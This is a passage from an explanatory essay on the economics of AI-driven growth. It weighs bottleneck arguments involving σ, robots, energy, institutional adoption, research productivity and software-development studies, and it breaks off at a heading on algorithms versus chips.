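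Construction time can matter even more than materials. Suppose that the factories make enough equipment to double their capacity every year, but each new mine, power station or plant takes three years to come into use. Capacity then doubles about every 2.4 years and grows about 18-fold in a decade, compared with about a thousandfold without the delay. That is still growth of 34% a year, above the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise find that delays of a few years in adding AI workers lower growth but leave it explosive.

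Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason could be that doubling the number of robots can roughly double the amount built, whereas doubling the number of researchers doesn't usually double the number of good ideas. As the copper example shows, this advantage lasts only as long as the robots also have twice as much to work with.

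### What it would cost to add AI workers

Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are about even. Part of their case is a feedback loop between people and ideas. In earlier centuries, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The loop weakened around 1900, when societies stopped having more children as they grew richer. AI workers would restore it, because firms can spend their profits on more of them.

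Ideas get harder to find, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that growth would still accelerate if doubling every input that people can produce, including AI workers, raised output by about 60% or more. Land and other fixed resources could therefore limit output considerably without preventing explosive growth. The estimate is based on each doubling raising output by the same percentage. If land is a strict complement to everything else, each doubling of the other inputs raises output by a smaller percentage than the one before, and the gain eventually falls below the 60% threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu recognise that such strong complementarity is possible.

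Another of their arguments does not depend on new ideas. They calculate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000 in chips and electricity at 2023 prices, based on an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. At that cost, an economy that saved 20% of its output could add AI workers fast enough for growth to exceed 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, the argument fails at 2023 prices, although they expect chips to keep getting cheaper.

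They acknowledge that the $15,000 does not include a robot, and say that industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one such robot, the economy would have to save about 83% of its output, by their formula. They cite East Asian countries as having saved 40%. With a $10,000 robot, the required rate is about 29%. So for physical work the argument depends at least as much on cheap robots as on cheap chips.

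They also consider partial automation. If AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost and all other resources move to the remaining 10%, output rises 100-fold when σ is 0.5. Even with Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, it rises about 27-fold. Jones and Tonetti's gains from automating cognitive work are much smaller mainly because that work is only a third of the economy, whereas automating 90% of tasks would require automating most physical work too. The 100-fold gain also assumes almost unlimited AI labour, but in 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu thought all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

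They see room to grow in both energy and land. By their figures, the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could rise at least a hundredfold even if nobody learned to use energy or land more efficiently, which would take more than 17 years at 30% annual growth. But these figures show how much energy people could eventually collect, not how fast they could build the solar panels.

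Erdil and Besiroglu use China as a guide to how fast factories and other physical capital can be built. Its economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% at its fastest, so explosive growth would require twice that peak rate. They think AI could help close the gap, and that land, energy and capital are unlikely to prevent an explosion. They find it a more compelling objection that general-purpose robots may take very long to develop, which would spread the gains over many decades. They consider this unlikely too, and think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years.

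### Automating every essential task

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens in the long run if AI can do all valuable work. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to turn a finite amount of compute into any kind of work that people do. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless that work expands or its price rises without limit. Producing energy, feeding people and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. He calls other work, such as crafts, hospitality and academic economics, supplementary because growth can continue even if nobody does more of it.

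Restrepo proves that, if AGI exists and compute keeps growing, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Suppose every house needs one unit of design and one unit of building work, and people can do ten units of building work a year. While only people can build, the economy can produce at most ten houses a year, however much compute it has. If AI learns both jobs, and each house takes 1 unit of compute to design and 9 to build, then 1,000 units of compute and the same ten units of human work can produce 109 houses. With 2,000 units of compute, the total rises to 209.

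Design and building are perfect complements in this example, yet neither limits growth, because more compute provides more of both. People still do ten units of building, but that work is now worth only the 90 units of compute it saves. A low σ therefore limits growth only while some essential input cannot expand with the others.

In Restrepo's model, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster, at compute's growth rate multiplied by 1 + 1/β, where a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. For example, if β is 3 and compute grows by 30% a year, output grows by 40% a year. Growth does not become infinite unless compute does, so this result is less dramatic than an industrial explosion.

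Restrepo assumes much of what the other technologies would have to achieve. He assumes that computers can control machines to do physical work, and he counts energy as part of "compute" where necessary, so his model starts with good robots and ample power. It also has an endlessly growing supply of chips. In *Discussion*, a reply to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that AI would also have to replace inputs such as materials and space, and that rare earth minerals could limit growth whatever AI can do. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, but his model does not show how.

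Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing as it has. And AI may be able to do a job long before it is the cheapest way to do it. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already perform, which found that employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Restrepo's model allows for such a delay. In it, firms automate gradually as they acquire more compute if compute is scarce, but in sudden jumps if algorithms are the constraint. He proves where the economy ends up but does not say when it will get there.

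Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation model in which growth in compute has to be paid for. Investment in chips, data centres and research increases compute, more compute automates more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Expanding any kind of capital quickly costs extra, and the model includes limits on energy. Users can also add a fixed resource, such as land, and choose how strongly AI and human work complement each other. They can then examine whether slow construction or fixed resources would delay growth.

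However, *GATE* assumes that tasks differ only in how much compute it takes to automate them, and does not separate manual from cognitive work. It also leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI. As a result, users can simulate a shortage of chips or land, but cannot directly simulate AI doing all office work while robots still struggle with simple physical tasks.

### How far this disagrees with the weak-link view

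When σ is below 1, output in the long run grows about as fast as the slowest essential input. This is consistent with the AI-first view, because AI could speed up that input. Suppose the slowest input improves by 2% a year, and so doubles in 35 years. If AI raises that rate to 20% and the input is still the slowest, it doubles in less than four years and the economy grows by about 20% a year.

The two views therefore disagree mainly about how much AI will speed up the slower fields, and how soon. Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario extends the historical rate of automation. *The industrial explosion* assumes that robots will become good enough to replace people in factories, and estimates how quickly production could grow afterwards. Its doubling times for robot factories do not include the time robots will take to become that good, so someone could accept all of them and still expect an ordinary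 economy for the next 20 years.

The stronger version of the AI-first view also needs more joint progress than the moderate one. The medical advances Amodei describes could begin in existing laboratories, with people doing the physical work and a small share of the world's electricity. A thousandfold increase in robots would need mines, power stations and chip plants to grow nearly as fast, and some of these take years to build.

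## The view that institutions and organisation are the missing parts

Better robots, chips and power stations change little if firms, hospitals and governments keep working as before. Some writers therefore think the list of five technologies leaves out what usually delays the benefits of a new one. Firms have to reorganise, workers need new skills, lawmakers and regulators have to permit the new methods, and customers have to trust them. This is a version of the weak-link view. Conversable Economist names organisational and political change as one of the O-rings that could limit growth from AI. The best-known evidence for this view is the history of the electric motor.

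### How factories learned to use electric motors

In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David (1990) estimates that they took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. The large productivity gains came later. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which points to a common cause.

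In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Replacing the engine with an electric motor brought only modest savings, and the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* notes that many factory owners still chose steam until about 1910. Others adopted "group drive", in which each motor turned a section of shafting and the machines attached to it. "Unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor, changed factories more. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work moved, instead of along a shaft. They could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, because the walls no longer had to support the shafts, and they could alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

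David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam factory makes a product for $80 in wages, fuel and materials. A new electric factory could make it for $60, but building the factory adds $30 per product. The owner keeps the steam factory because $80 is less than $90. Someone building from scratch would choose electricity, since the product would cost $110 to make in a new steam factory with the same building cost.

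Organisation explains only part of the productivity surge. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914 as utilities built large central power stations and connected them over wider areas, helped by political changes that largely freed them from regulation by individual towns. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright think the surge came from electrification and the new labour market together. The history therefore supports the case for joint progress as well as reorganisation, because factories needed both cheap power and a new layout.

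The comparison with electrification may overstate the delay for office work, because a firm can run AI software on computers it already owns, without abandoning its building. Factories that have to be rebuilt around robots are more like those that converted to electricity. Delays can also shorten. IMF (2025) research on earlier technological revolutions found that productivity gains came sooner from computing than from steam. But a long wait does not guarantee large gains. The economist Paul Krugman accepts electrification as a good comparison, and adds that the productivity boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early.

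### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may exist only in the statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that technologies like AI require large investments, such as in new processes and skills, that national accounts mostly miss.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. One year, ten of them spend their time redesigning the work and retraining their colleagues instead of making units. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the firm has produced a better way of working. The next year, all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units, so measured productivity rises by 28%. This overstates the improvement, because part of the extra output is a return on the earlier redesign, which statisticians never counted as an input. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like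 a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for such investments related to computer hardware and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. Weak productivity statistics in the early years of AI are therefore poor evidence that it is failing, but they are not good evidence that it will succeed either, since a reorganisation that never pays off can produce the same early statistics.

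### Invention, application and diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI's effects to be profound but to take decades. They separate the invention of a capability from its application in a product and from diffusion, in which people and organisations start using the product and adapt to it. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is application, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

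Each stage has its own limits on speed. Users tend to learn what a tool is good for slowly but predictably. Changing a law or a whole industry's procedures requires many people to act together and may not happen for a very long time. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

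They also argue that AI often speeds up the wrong part of a job. Earlier technology already made the easy parts efficient, and the remaining bottlenecks often come from regulation or other outside constraints. In competitive fields such as law, greater productivity may only create more work for the other side, so AI could make some institutions slower. The Gradient gives an example from town planning, where an opponent of a new building can use a chatbot to write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, and an official then has to answer it.

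Narayanan and Kapoor say that their forecast does not depend on AI progress stalling. They think faster improvement in AI would not remove limits outside the technology. But Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that their essay assumes each round of AI progress has to wait for wide use of the one before. If laboratories can develop far more capable systems without wide use of earlier ones, firms may face a very different technology before they have adapted to today's. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens similarly objects that effects that start gradually need not stay gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself recursively.

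### Whether more ideas would be enough

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American policy research organisation, raises a related doubt about Amodei's "country of geniuses". In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, the growth rate equals the number of researchers multiplied by their efficiency. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth was weak. The usual explanation is that ideas have become harder to find, as Jones and Tonetti assume in their model.

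EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* favours newer research by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who examined more than four decades of data on American firms' research spending, patents and growth. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per dollar as they used to, and the link between ideas and a firm's growth has stayed fairly stable. Instead, trends common to all firms have pulled growth down. EIG suggests this may be because ideas spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, the labour force grows more slowly, and large firms use political connections to hold off competitors. Fort and colleagues did not test these explanations.

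A drag on all firms would not by itself stop additional ideas from raising growth. If ideas add four percentage points to firms' growth and the drag subtracts two, doubling the contribution of ideas would raise growth from two points to six. EIG's pessimism would follow only if the drag got worse as ideas multiplied, or if firms grew mainly by taking customers from one another, which adds little to the economy as a whole. The second is a real possibility, and it would explain why ideas look productive in firm-level data but not in national statistics.

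### Technologies that existed but spread slowly

The Gradient essay gives two examples of institutions holding back a technology that already works. In 1954 people hoped that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter, but its share of the world's primary energy has stagnated since the 1990s. London pays its Underground drivers nearly twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace them partly or wholly has existed for decades.

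Nuclear power is the weaker example. Reactors are expensive to build, and the essay does not separate the cost of regulation from the cost of engineering, so the engineering alone may have kept nuclear power too expensive. Driverless trains are a better test because other cities use them. Copenhagen's metro, for example, has had no drivers since it opened in 2002. But designing a new driverless line is easier than converting an old one, much as building an electric factory was easier than converting a steam-powered one. Drivers' wages are also only part of the cost of running a railway, and the saving may not be worth a long strike. Opponents of a technology that promised a tenfold gain would face much more pressure.

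Slow cases are easy to pick, but mobile phones spread quickly. Broader evidence comes from the economists Comin and Mestieri, whom the essay also cites. They found that differences in how intensively countries used new technologies explain much of the difference in their incomes during the twentieth century. This fits the view that use matters as much as invention, although rich countries can also afford to use more technology.

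### How much people use AI at work

Counts of users can overstate how established AI is at work. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, reports that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The estimate dates from 2025 or earlier, so the share of hours is probably higher now.

The share of hours is the fairer comparison with electric motors, because David measured the share of factories' mechanical power that came from motors, not how many factories owned one. By that measure, AI was no further along than electric motors were in 1899.

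Narayanan and Kapoor find a similar gap in medicine. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, so this figure may also be out of date.

Figures on use cannot show whether firms benefit from AI, and profits would not be conclusive either. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs and competition forces them all to cut prices, customers gain but profits stay the same. Flat profits could also mean firms are at the bottom of a J-curve, or that AI is not yet helping them much.

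### Could AI do the reorganising?

People who expect faster change often point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people trying a free chatbot have not yet changed how they work. They add that the number of users took about another year to double, though that is still fast. They report that, almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day.

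A later change to ChatGPT weakens their case a little. OpenAI made it select the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. This removed a barrier that users had not learned to overcome. Product changes can fix a confusing menu, but they cannot settle who is liable if a hospital's AI misses a tumour.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, might also do some of the reorganisation. They could record how a firm works, rewrite its software, propose a better arrangement and instruct the staff. A reader of EIG's essay added that AI systems, unlike human workers, can copy what they have learned to one another in seconds. However, Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) relays an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that when a technology speeds up its own improvement, organisations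 do not necessarily adopt it at the same accelerating rate.

The displacement in that title is the process, described by the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in which new firms drive out old ones. If new firms organise themselves around AI from the start, nobody has to persuade the old ones to change. Much of the gain from electric factories in the 1920s came from new plants, which is an encouraging precedent. But a new firm can enter software or advertising far more easily than it can open a hospital or build an electricity network.

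There is little evidence so far that agents can reorganise a firm by themselves. In 2025, OpenAI was sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help fit AI into their work, which suggests that people still did much of the reorganising. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreements about whether AI will transform society depend more on people's views of technological history than on technical facts. That seems right here, since people who take the electric motor as a guide will expect decades of adjustment, much longer than those who think of AI as a new kind of worker.

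### A sixth item or a limit on the other five

Laws and permits affect the benefits of AI mostly by delaying the five technologies. Grid permits slow the supply of energy, and trial regulation slows biotechnology. Listing "institutions" as a sixth item would hide the fact that different authorities control these delays. Suppose each of the five technologies needs four years of construction and three years of approvals, and work on all five starts together. They are ready after seven years. If the government abolishes approvals for power stations alone, the power stations are ready after four years, but the other technologies still take seven.

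Reorganisation by users, by contrast, does belong on the list as a sixth item, because it remains to be done even when all five technologies work. If firms in the same example need another five years to rebuild their operations, the full benefit arrives after twelve years. Cutting a year from the rebuilding brings the benefit forward by a year, whichever technology was slowest. Firms can shorten the wait by starting before all five technologies are ready, but only where the early versions are useful enough to rebuild around.

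How much either delay matters depends on the benefit. A new drug needs approval before doctors can change how they treat patients, and a house built by robots needs planning permission and a builder willing to work differently. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home doesn't need a permit or a reorganised firm, which may help explain why many people used AI before they spent much of their working time using it.

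## How strongly the parts hold each other back

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Their beliefs about the economic effects depend partly on the value they assume for σ. Under Jones and Tonetti's static formula, unlimited cognitive work would add about a fifth to output if σ is 0.3, but would more than triple output if σ is 0.75.

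### What better machines add to research

Research is a good place to examine this, because all three views expect much of AI's effect to come from speeding up discovery. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) says that anyone predicting what AI will do for a research field has to ask what share of the tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how much the tasks depend on one another.

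In his 2025 model of a laboratory with a fixed budget, Jones measures that dependence with θ, or (σ−1)/σ. It is 0 when σ is 1, −1 when σ is 0.5 and −3 when σ is 0.25, so a more negative θ means tighter bottlenecks. In the model, people can do every task, and machines, which include microscopes, centrifuges and telescopes as well as AI, can do some. Official figures suggest that about two thirds of research spending pays for people, so Jones usually gives machines the remaining third.

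Suppose machines become infinitely good at some of the tasks. Those tasks then cost nothing, and Jones's result simplifies to

gain in the rate of progress = (1/r)^(1/(1−σ))

where r is the share of the original budget that paid for all the other tasks. When θ is −1, the exponent is 2, so the gains are easy to work out:

- If machines become infinitely good at everything they already do, only the human tasks remain. They took two thirds of the budget, so progress speeds up by 1.5², or 2.25 times.
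- If AI covers only half of the machines' tasks, and the instruments and buildings stay as they are, r is five sixths and progress speeds up 1.44 times.
- If machines are infinitely good at their own tasks and AI also takes over 25% of the human ones, r is one half and the ceiling is 4 times.
- If AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, r is one fifteenth and the ceiling is 225 times.

Jones's threshold for transformative AI is a tenfold gain, which requires r to fall to about 0.32. AI would therefore have to take over about 53% of human research tasks, no matter how intelligent it was.

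The last two cases assume that microscopes and particle accelerators become infinitely good along with AI. If this equipment doesn't improve and accounts for a sixth of the budget, the same formula gives a maximum gain of 18 times instead of 225 when AI takes over 90% of human tasks. A tenfold gain then requires AI to take over about 78% of those tasks instead of 53%. This is the model's clearest support for the idea of joint progress, because the unimproved equipment matters more as AI takes over more human work.

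AI does not need infinite intelligence to produce large gains if it does enough of the work. Jones assumes that machines now do half of all research tasks. For a tenfold gain, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive if AI took over 60% of the tasks humans now do, and about 10 times as productive if it took over 80%. But taking over more tasks is not enough by itself. If machines took over every human task and were only as good at the new tasks as they are, on average, at their present ones, progress would speed up only 2.25 times.

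Amodei's forecast fits the model better than these limits might suggest. He expects AI to do a biologist's whole job, and if AI did all the human tasks perfectly while the equipment stayed the same, the ceiling would be 36 times. But some of a biologist's work is done by hand, and if AI only tells a technician what to do, the technician's part is still a human task and r stays higher.

### How much depends on σ

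Jones's headline figures are for a θ of −1. The outer columns of this table apply the same formula to other values.

| | σ = 0.25 (θ = −3) | σ = 0.5 (θ = −1) | σ = 0.75 (θ = −1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infinitely good at half of machines' tasks | 1.3 times | 1.44 times | 2.1 times |
| Machines infinitely good at all their present tasks | 1.7 times | 2.25 times | 5.1 times |
| The same, and AI takes over 25% of human tasks | 2.5 times | 4 times | 16 times |
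| The same, and AI takes over 90% of human tasks | 37 times | 225 times | about 50,000 times |
| Share of human tasks AI must take over for a tenfold gain | 73% | 53% | 16% |

If σ is 0.75, AI could transform research while people still did most of the human tasks, but if σ is 0.25, AI would have to take over almost three quarters of those tasks. Uncertainty about σ therefore matters most when AI can do some of the work but not nearly all of it. If people have nothing left to do and the equipment is as good as the AI, r is zero and σ makes no difference.

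All these figures describe the initial effect of better AI. Some of the gain fades as ideas get harder to find. Jones cites evidence of this in both economic growth and chip improvement, so a tenfold jump in research would probably not keep growth ten times as high.

### Why 2.25 and not 1.5

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, get a smaller gain than Benjamin Jones from what looks like the same assumption. They quote the 50% that the static formula gives for infinitely good cognitive work, whereas Jones's first case gives 125%. In both, the share is one third and σ is 0.5.

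The difference is what happens to the money that AI saves. For example, a laboratory spends $1 million on machines and $2 million on people. If the machines' tasks become free and the laboratory keeps the same staff, its output rises to 1.5 times the original level, which is the static result. If it also spends the $1 million it saved on hiring 50% more people, every human task expands by half. That multiplies output by another 1.5, to 2.25 times the original level.

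So the larger figure, 2.25, assumes that the laboratory can hire 50% more people at the same wage. One laboratory probably can, and Jones defends the assumption for research as a whole because research is only about 3% of the economy. But trained scientists are scarce even if workers in general are not, and if every laboratory tried to expand at once, much of the money would go to higher salaries. For the first few years after a surge in AI, 1.5 may therefore be more accurate than 2.25.

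The choice of formula can matter more than either adjustment. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl divide research into choosing questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them, and they multiply the productivity of the four stages together. Multiplication corresponds to a θ of 0. If AI makes design ten times as productive, science becomes ten times as productive, even if testing hasn't improved. They still describe the stages as bottlenecks, because an unproductive stage lowers the productivity of the whole process. Unlike in Jones's formula, however, a slow stage never puts an upper limit on what the others can add.

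### What the estimates measure

Jones favours a θ of −1 partly because of his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They looked at how research output varied with the people who contributed to it in each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found θ to be below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. If θ is −1, a team of two people with abilities of 1 and 9 does about as well as a team of two people who both have an ability of 1.8, even though the first team's average ability is 5.

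This is good evidence that research has weak links, but weaker evidence about AI, because Ahmadpoor and Jones only compared human researchers with one another. A poor co-author may spoil a paper for very different reasons than a shortage of experiments would limit a laboratory full of AI researchers. Jones thinks the same principles apply to machines, which is plausible but untested.

For whole economies, economists usually estimate how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite Gechert and colleagues (2022), who review earlier studies and argue for an average of 0.3, Young (2025), who finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021), who find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat all these estimates as upper limits on σ. When wages rise, firms can buy more machines for the tasks machines already do, or hand new tasks to machines. The second response makes capital and labour look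 easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves are.

These studies show that people and machines have been complements, but none of them measures how well algorithms can make up for missing laboratory equipment, or chips for missing robots. The claim that the five technologies hold each other back needs estimates for those pairs, and economists take the numbers in their models from other sources.

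### A hundred million times more transistors

Computing provides a different kind of evidence, because hardly any other input has become so much more plentiful. Since the 1970s, the number of transistors in a desktop computer has grown 100-million-fold, while American income per person has not quite tripled. If computing could easily substitute for other inputs, output should have risen far more.

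The AI system AlphaFold almost completely solved the important problem of predicting the shapes of proteins, but Benjamin Jones thinks this alone does not speed up drug design very much.

Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. A falling share is what we would expect if σ is below 1.

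However, the fall is much too small to show that σ is as low as 0.3. Suppose computing became 100 times as plentiful, relative to other inputs, after 2000, and computers kept doing the same tasks. If σ were 0.3, their share would have fallen from 4.3% to about 0.0001%. The actual fall, to 3.0%, implies a σ of about 0.92.

The likely explanation, which Jones and Tonetti's model provides, is that firms kept finding new tasks for computers. Both numbers can then be right, because a low σ measures how little a faster computer adds to a fixed way of working, and a figure close to 1 measures the effect when firms have two decades to change how they work. A forecast for the next two years should probably use the low number, but it is much less obvious that a forecast for 2045 should.

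### Programmers write far more code than they release

Programming is the best current test of what happens when one step of a process improves much faster than the others, because AI has very quickly made writing code take much less work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

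They followed the code through several stages. Programmers bundle changes into "commits", propose groups of commits to their colleagues as "pull requests", and eventually publish a version of the program as a "release". Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced:

| Stage | Output compared with developers who had no AI tools |
|---|---|
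| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits came with only a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between one stage's output and the human effort at the next. At that value, if the two inputs have equal weight and human effort stays fixed, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by 26%.

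The users of all this software gained even less. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release has not. A larger share of new apps now fail to find even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to discover them, and the data don't show which.

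The estimate of 0.25 could be wrong in either direction. AI tends to write long-winded code, so 17 times as many lines may contain only a few times as much useful work, in which case the later stages limit output less than the estimate suggests. Counting releases also ignores their size, so a release with three times as many new features still counts as one. On the other hand, the model treats human effort at the later stages as fixed. If developers put some of the time they saved into reviewing and publishing, that extra effort accounts for part of the 30%, and the bottleneck is tighter than the estimate suggests.

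Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply to other fields and do not cover software that firms write for their own use. But programming should be one of the easier cases, because it needs no robots or laboratory and code moves instantly from one stage to the next. σ is unlikely to be higher in fields where the slow step is construction or a clinical trial.

### One company's way around the bottleneck

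A second study shows what a firm can do about such a bottleneck. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month, though announcing the target had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. At most a fifth of the increase came from working more days. The additional pull requests were larger than before and contained more new features and bug fixes, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

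Reviewing became the slow step, with each reviewer handling about twice as many pull requests. Within months, automated tools were checking more of the code than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. But the share of merged code that developers had to undo or repair did not rise.

This company's experience illustrates both weak-link theory and the main rebuttal to it. Human review limited the company's output, as the theory predicts, but in less than a year the company came to rely on human review less. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also describes a second company, StrongDM, which has gone further and instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code at all.

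There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper limit than an average. The gain was large in code collections started since 2022 and almost absent in older ones, much as electric motors helped new factories most. Merged pull requests also don't measure sales or customer satisfaction, and counting undone changes catches only the mistakes that somebody has noticed. *Level Up!* warns that hurried reviewing may cause problems later, which a study that ends in April 2026 would miss.

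### Whether the bottlenecks loosen with time

The most serious objection to low values of σ is that they describe production as it is organised now. When one input becomes cheap, people redesign the process to use more of it and less of whatever is scarce. Examples include the company's treatment of code review and the small fall in computers' share of income. On this view, the ceiling of 2.25 holds only if production stays organised as it is, whereas firms and laboratories do change how they work.

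In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth can explode only if Φ exceeds 1. Raising σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts Φ from just under 1 to about 1.3. If the rate at which machines take over tasks doubles instead, Φ rises to about 1.8. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that the slow growth Charles Jones projects comes almost entirely from his low σ and hardly at all from the automation rate.

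Economists have a partial reply to the objection, which is that redesign has loosened bottlenecks but not removed them. Their estimates for capital and labour already reflect some redesign, since firms were free to hand new tasks to machines, yet the estimates are still below 1. The figure for computing is also below 1, at 0.92, even after some of the fastest improvement in history.

New tools can also create new work for people. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's discussion of particle physics, where computers transformed some central tasks but people have continued to do a high share of the important ones. If AI suggests thousands of promising materials, somebody has to decide which to make and then test whether they are useful.

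"Rising elasticity" can mean that one task becomes a better substitute for another, or that machines learn to do the slow task. At the company He and colleagues studied, a machine learned to review code, and nothing suggests that writing more code became a better substitute for careful review. In Jones's terms, σ stayed the same and r fell. The objection is therefore a prediction about how quickly machines can take over the slow tasks, which will differ from task to task. The company could replace reviewers by running more software, but it could not have replaced electricians or a power station that way.

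The weak-link view is therefore strongest over a few years and for physical work, and weakest over decades and for work at a computer. A σ between 0.25 and 0.5 seems to describe fairly well how tasks fit together before anyone reorganises them, but it is a poor guide to 2045 without a separate estimate of which tasks will still need people or slow equipment by then.

### What would settle it

Ordinary AI benchmarks do not measure how strongly the parts hold each other back. Most report the percentage of questions or steps that a system gets right, an average in which strengths make up for weaknesses. If a project has 20 essential steps and an AI gets each right 95% of the time, it completes the project only 36% of the time. Jones proposes instead that researchers choose a real outcome, list the tasks that lead to it, measure people and AI on each one, and then vary the inputs to see how the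 outcome changes. PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, already breaks the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks, so the method is feasible at least for research done on computers.

Small changes to one input would reveal little about σ. With two equally important inputs, doubling one raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, a difference that noise in an experiment could easily hide. Increasing one input a hundredfold makes the two cases easy to distinguish, because output rises to about 2 times its original level in the first and about 30 times in the second.

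An even better test would change both inputs, giving some laboratories far more AI, others twice the capacity for experiments, and a third group both. A hundredfold increase in analysis raises the gain from doubling experiments from 33% to 98% if σ is 0.5, but lowers it from 46% to 8% if σ is 2. Even if the exact figures were unreliable, the direction of the change would show whether AI makes laboratory capacity more or less valuable.

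Such an experiment would have to run for years, with σ measured repeatedly. If σ were low in the first year and much higher in the fifth, that would support the prediction that laboratories will redesign their work to get around the bottleneck. If σ stayed low while AI kept improving, more intelligence would not help laboratories much until they got better equipment.

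## Whether better algorithms can do without more chips

AI companies have always improved their algorithms and bought more chips at the same time, so nobody has seen how much better algorithms could achieve alone. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Meanwhile, better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three to six each year. If algorithms could keep improving on existing chips, a shortage of new chips would hardly delay the benefits of AI.

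### The software feedback loop

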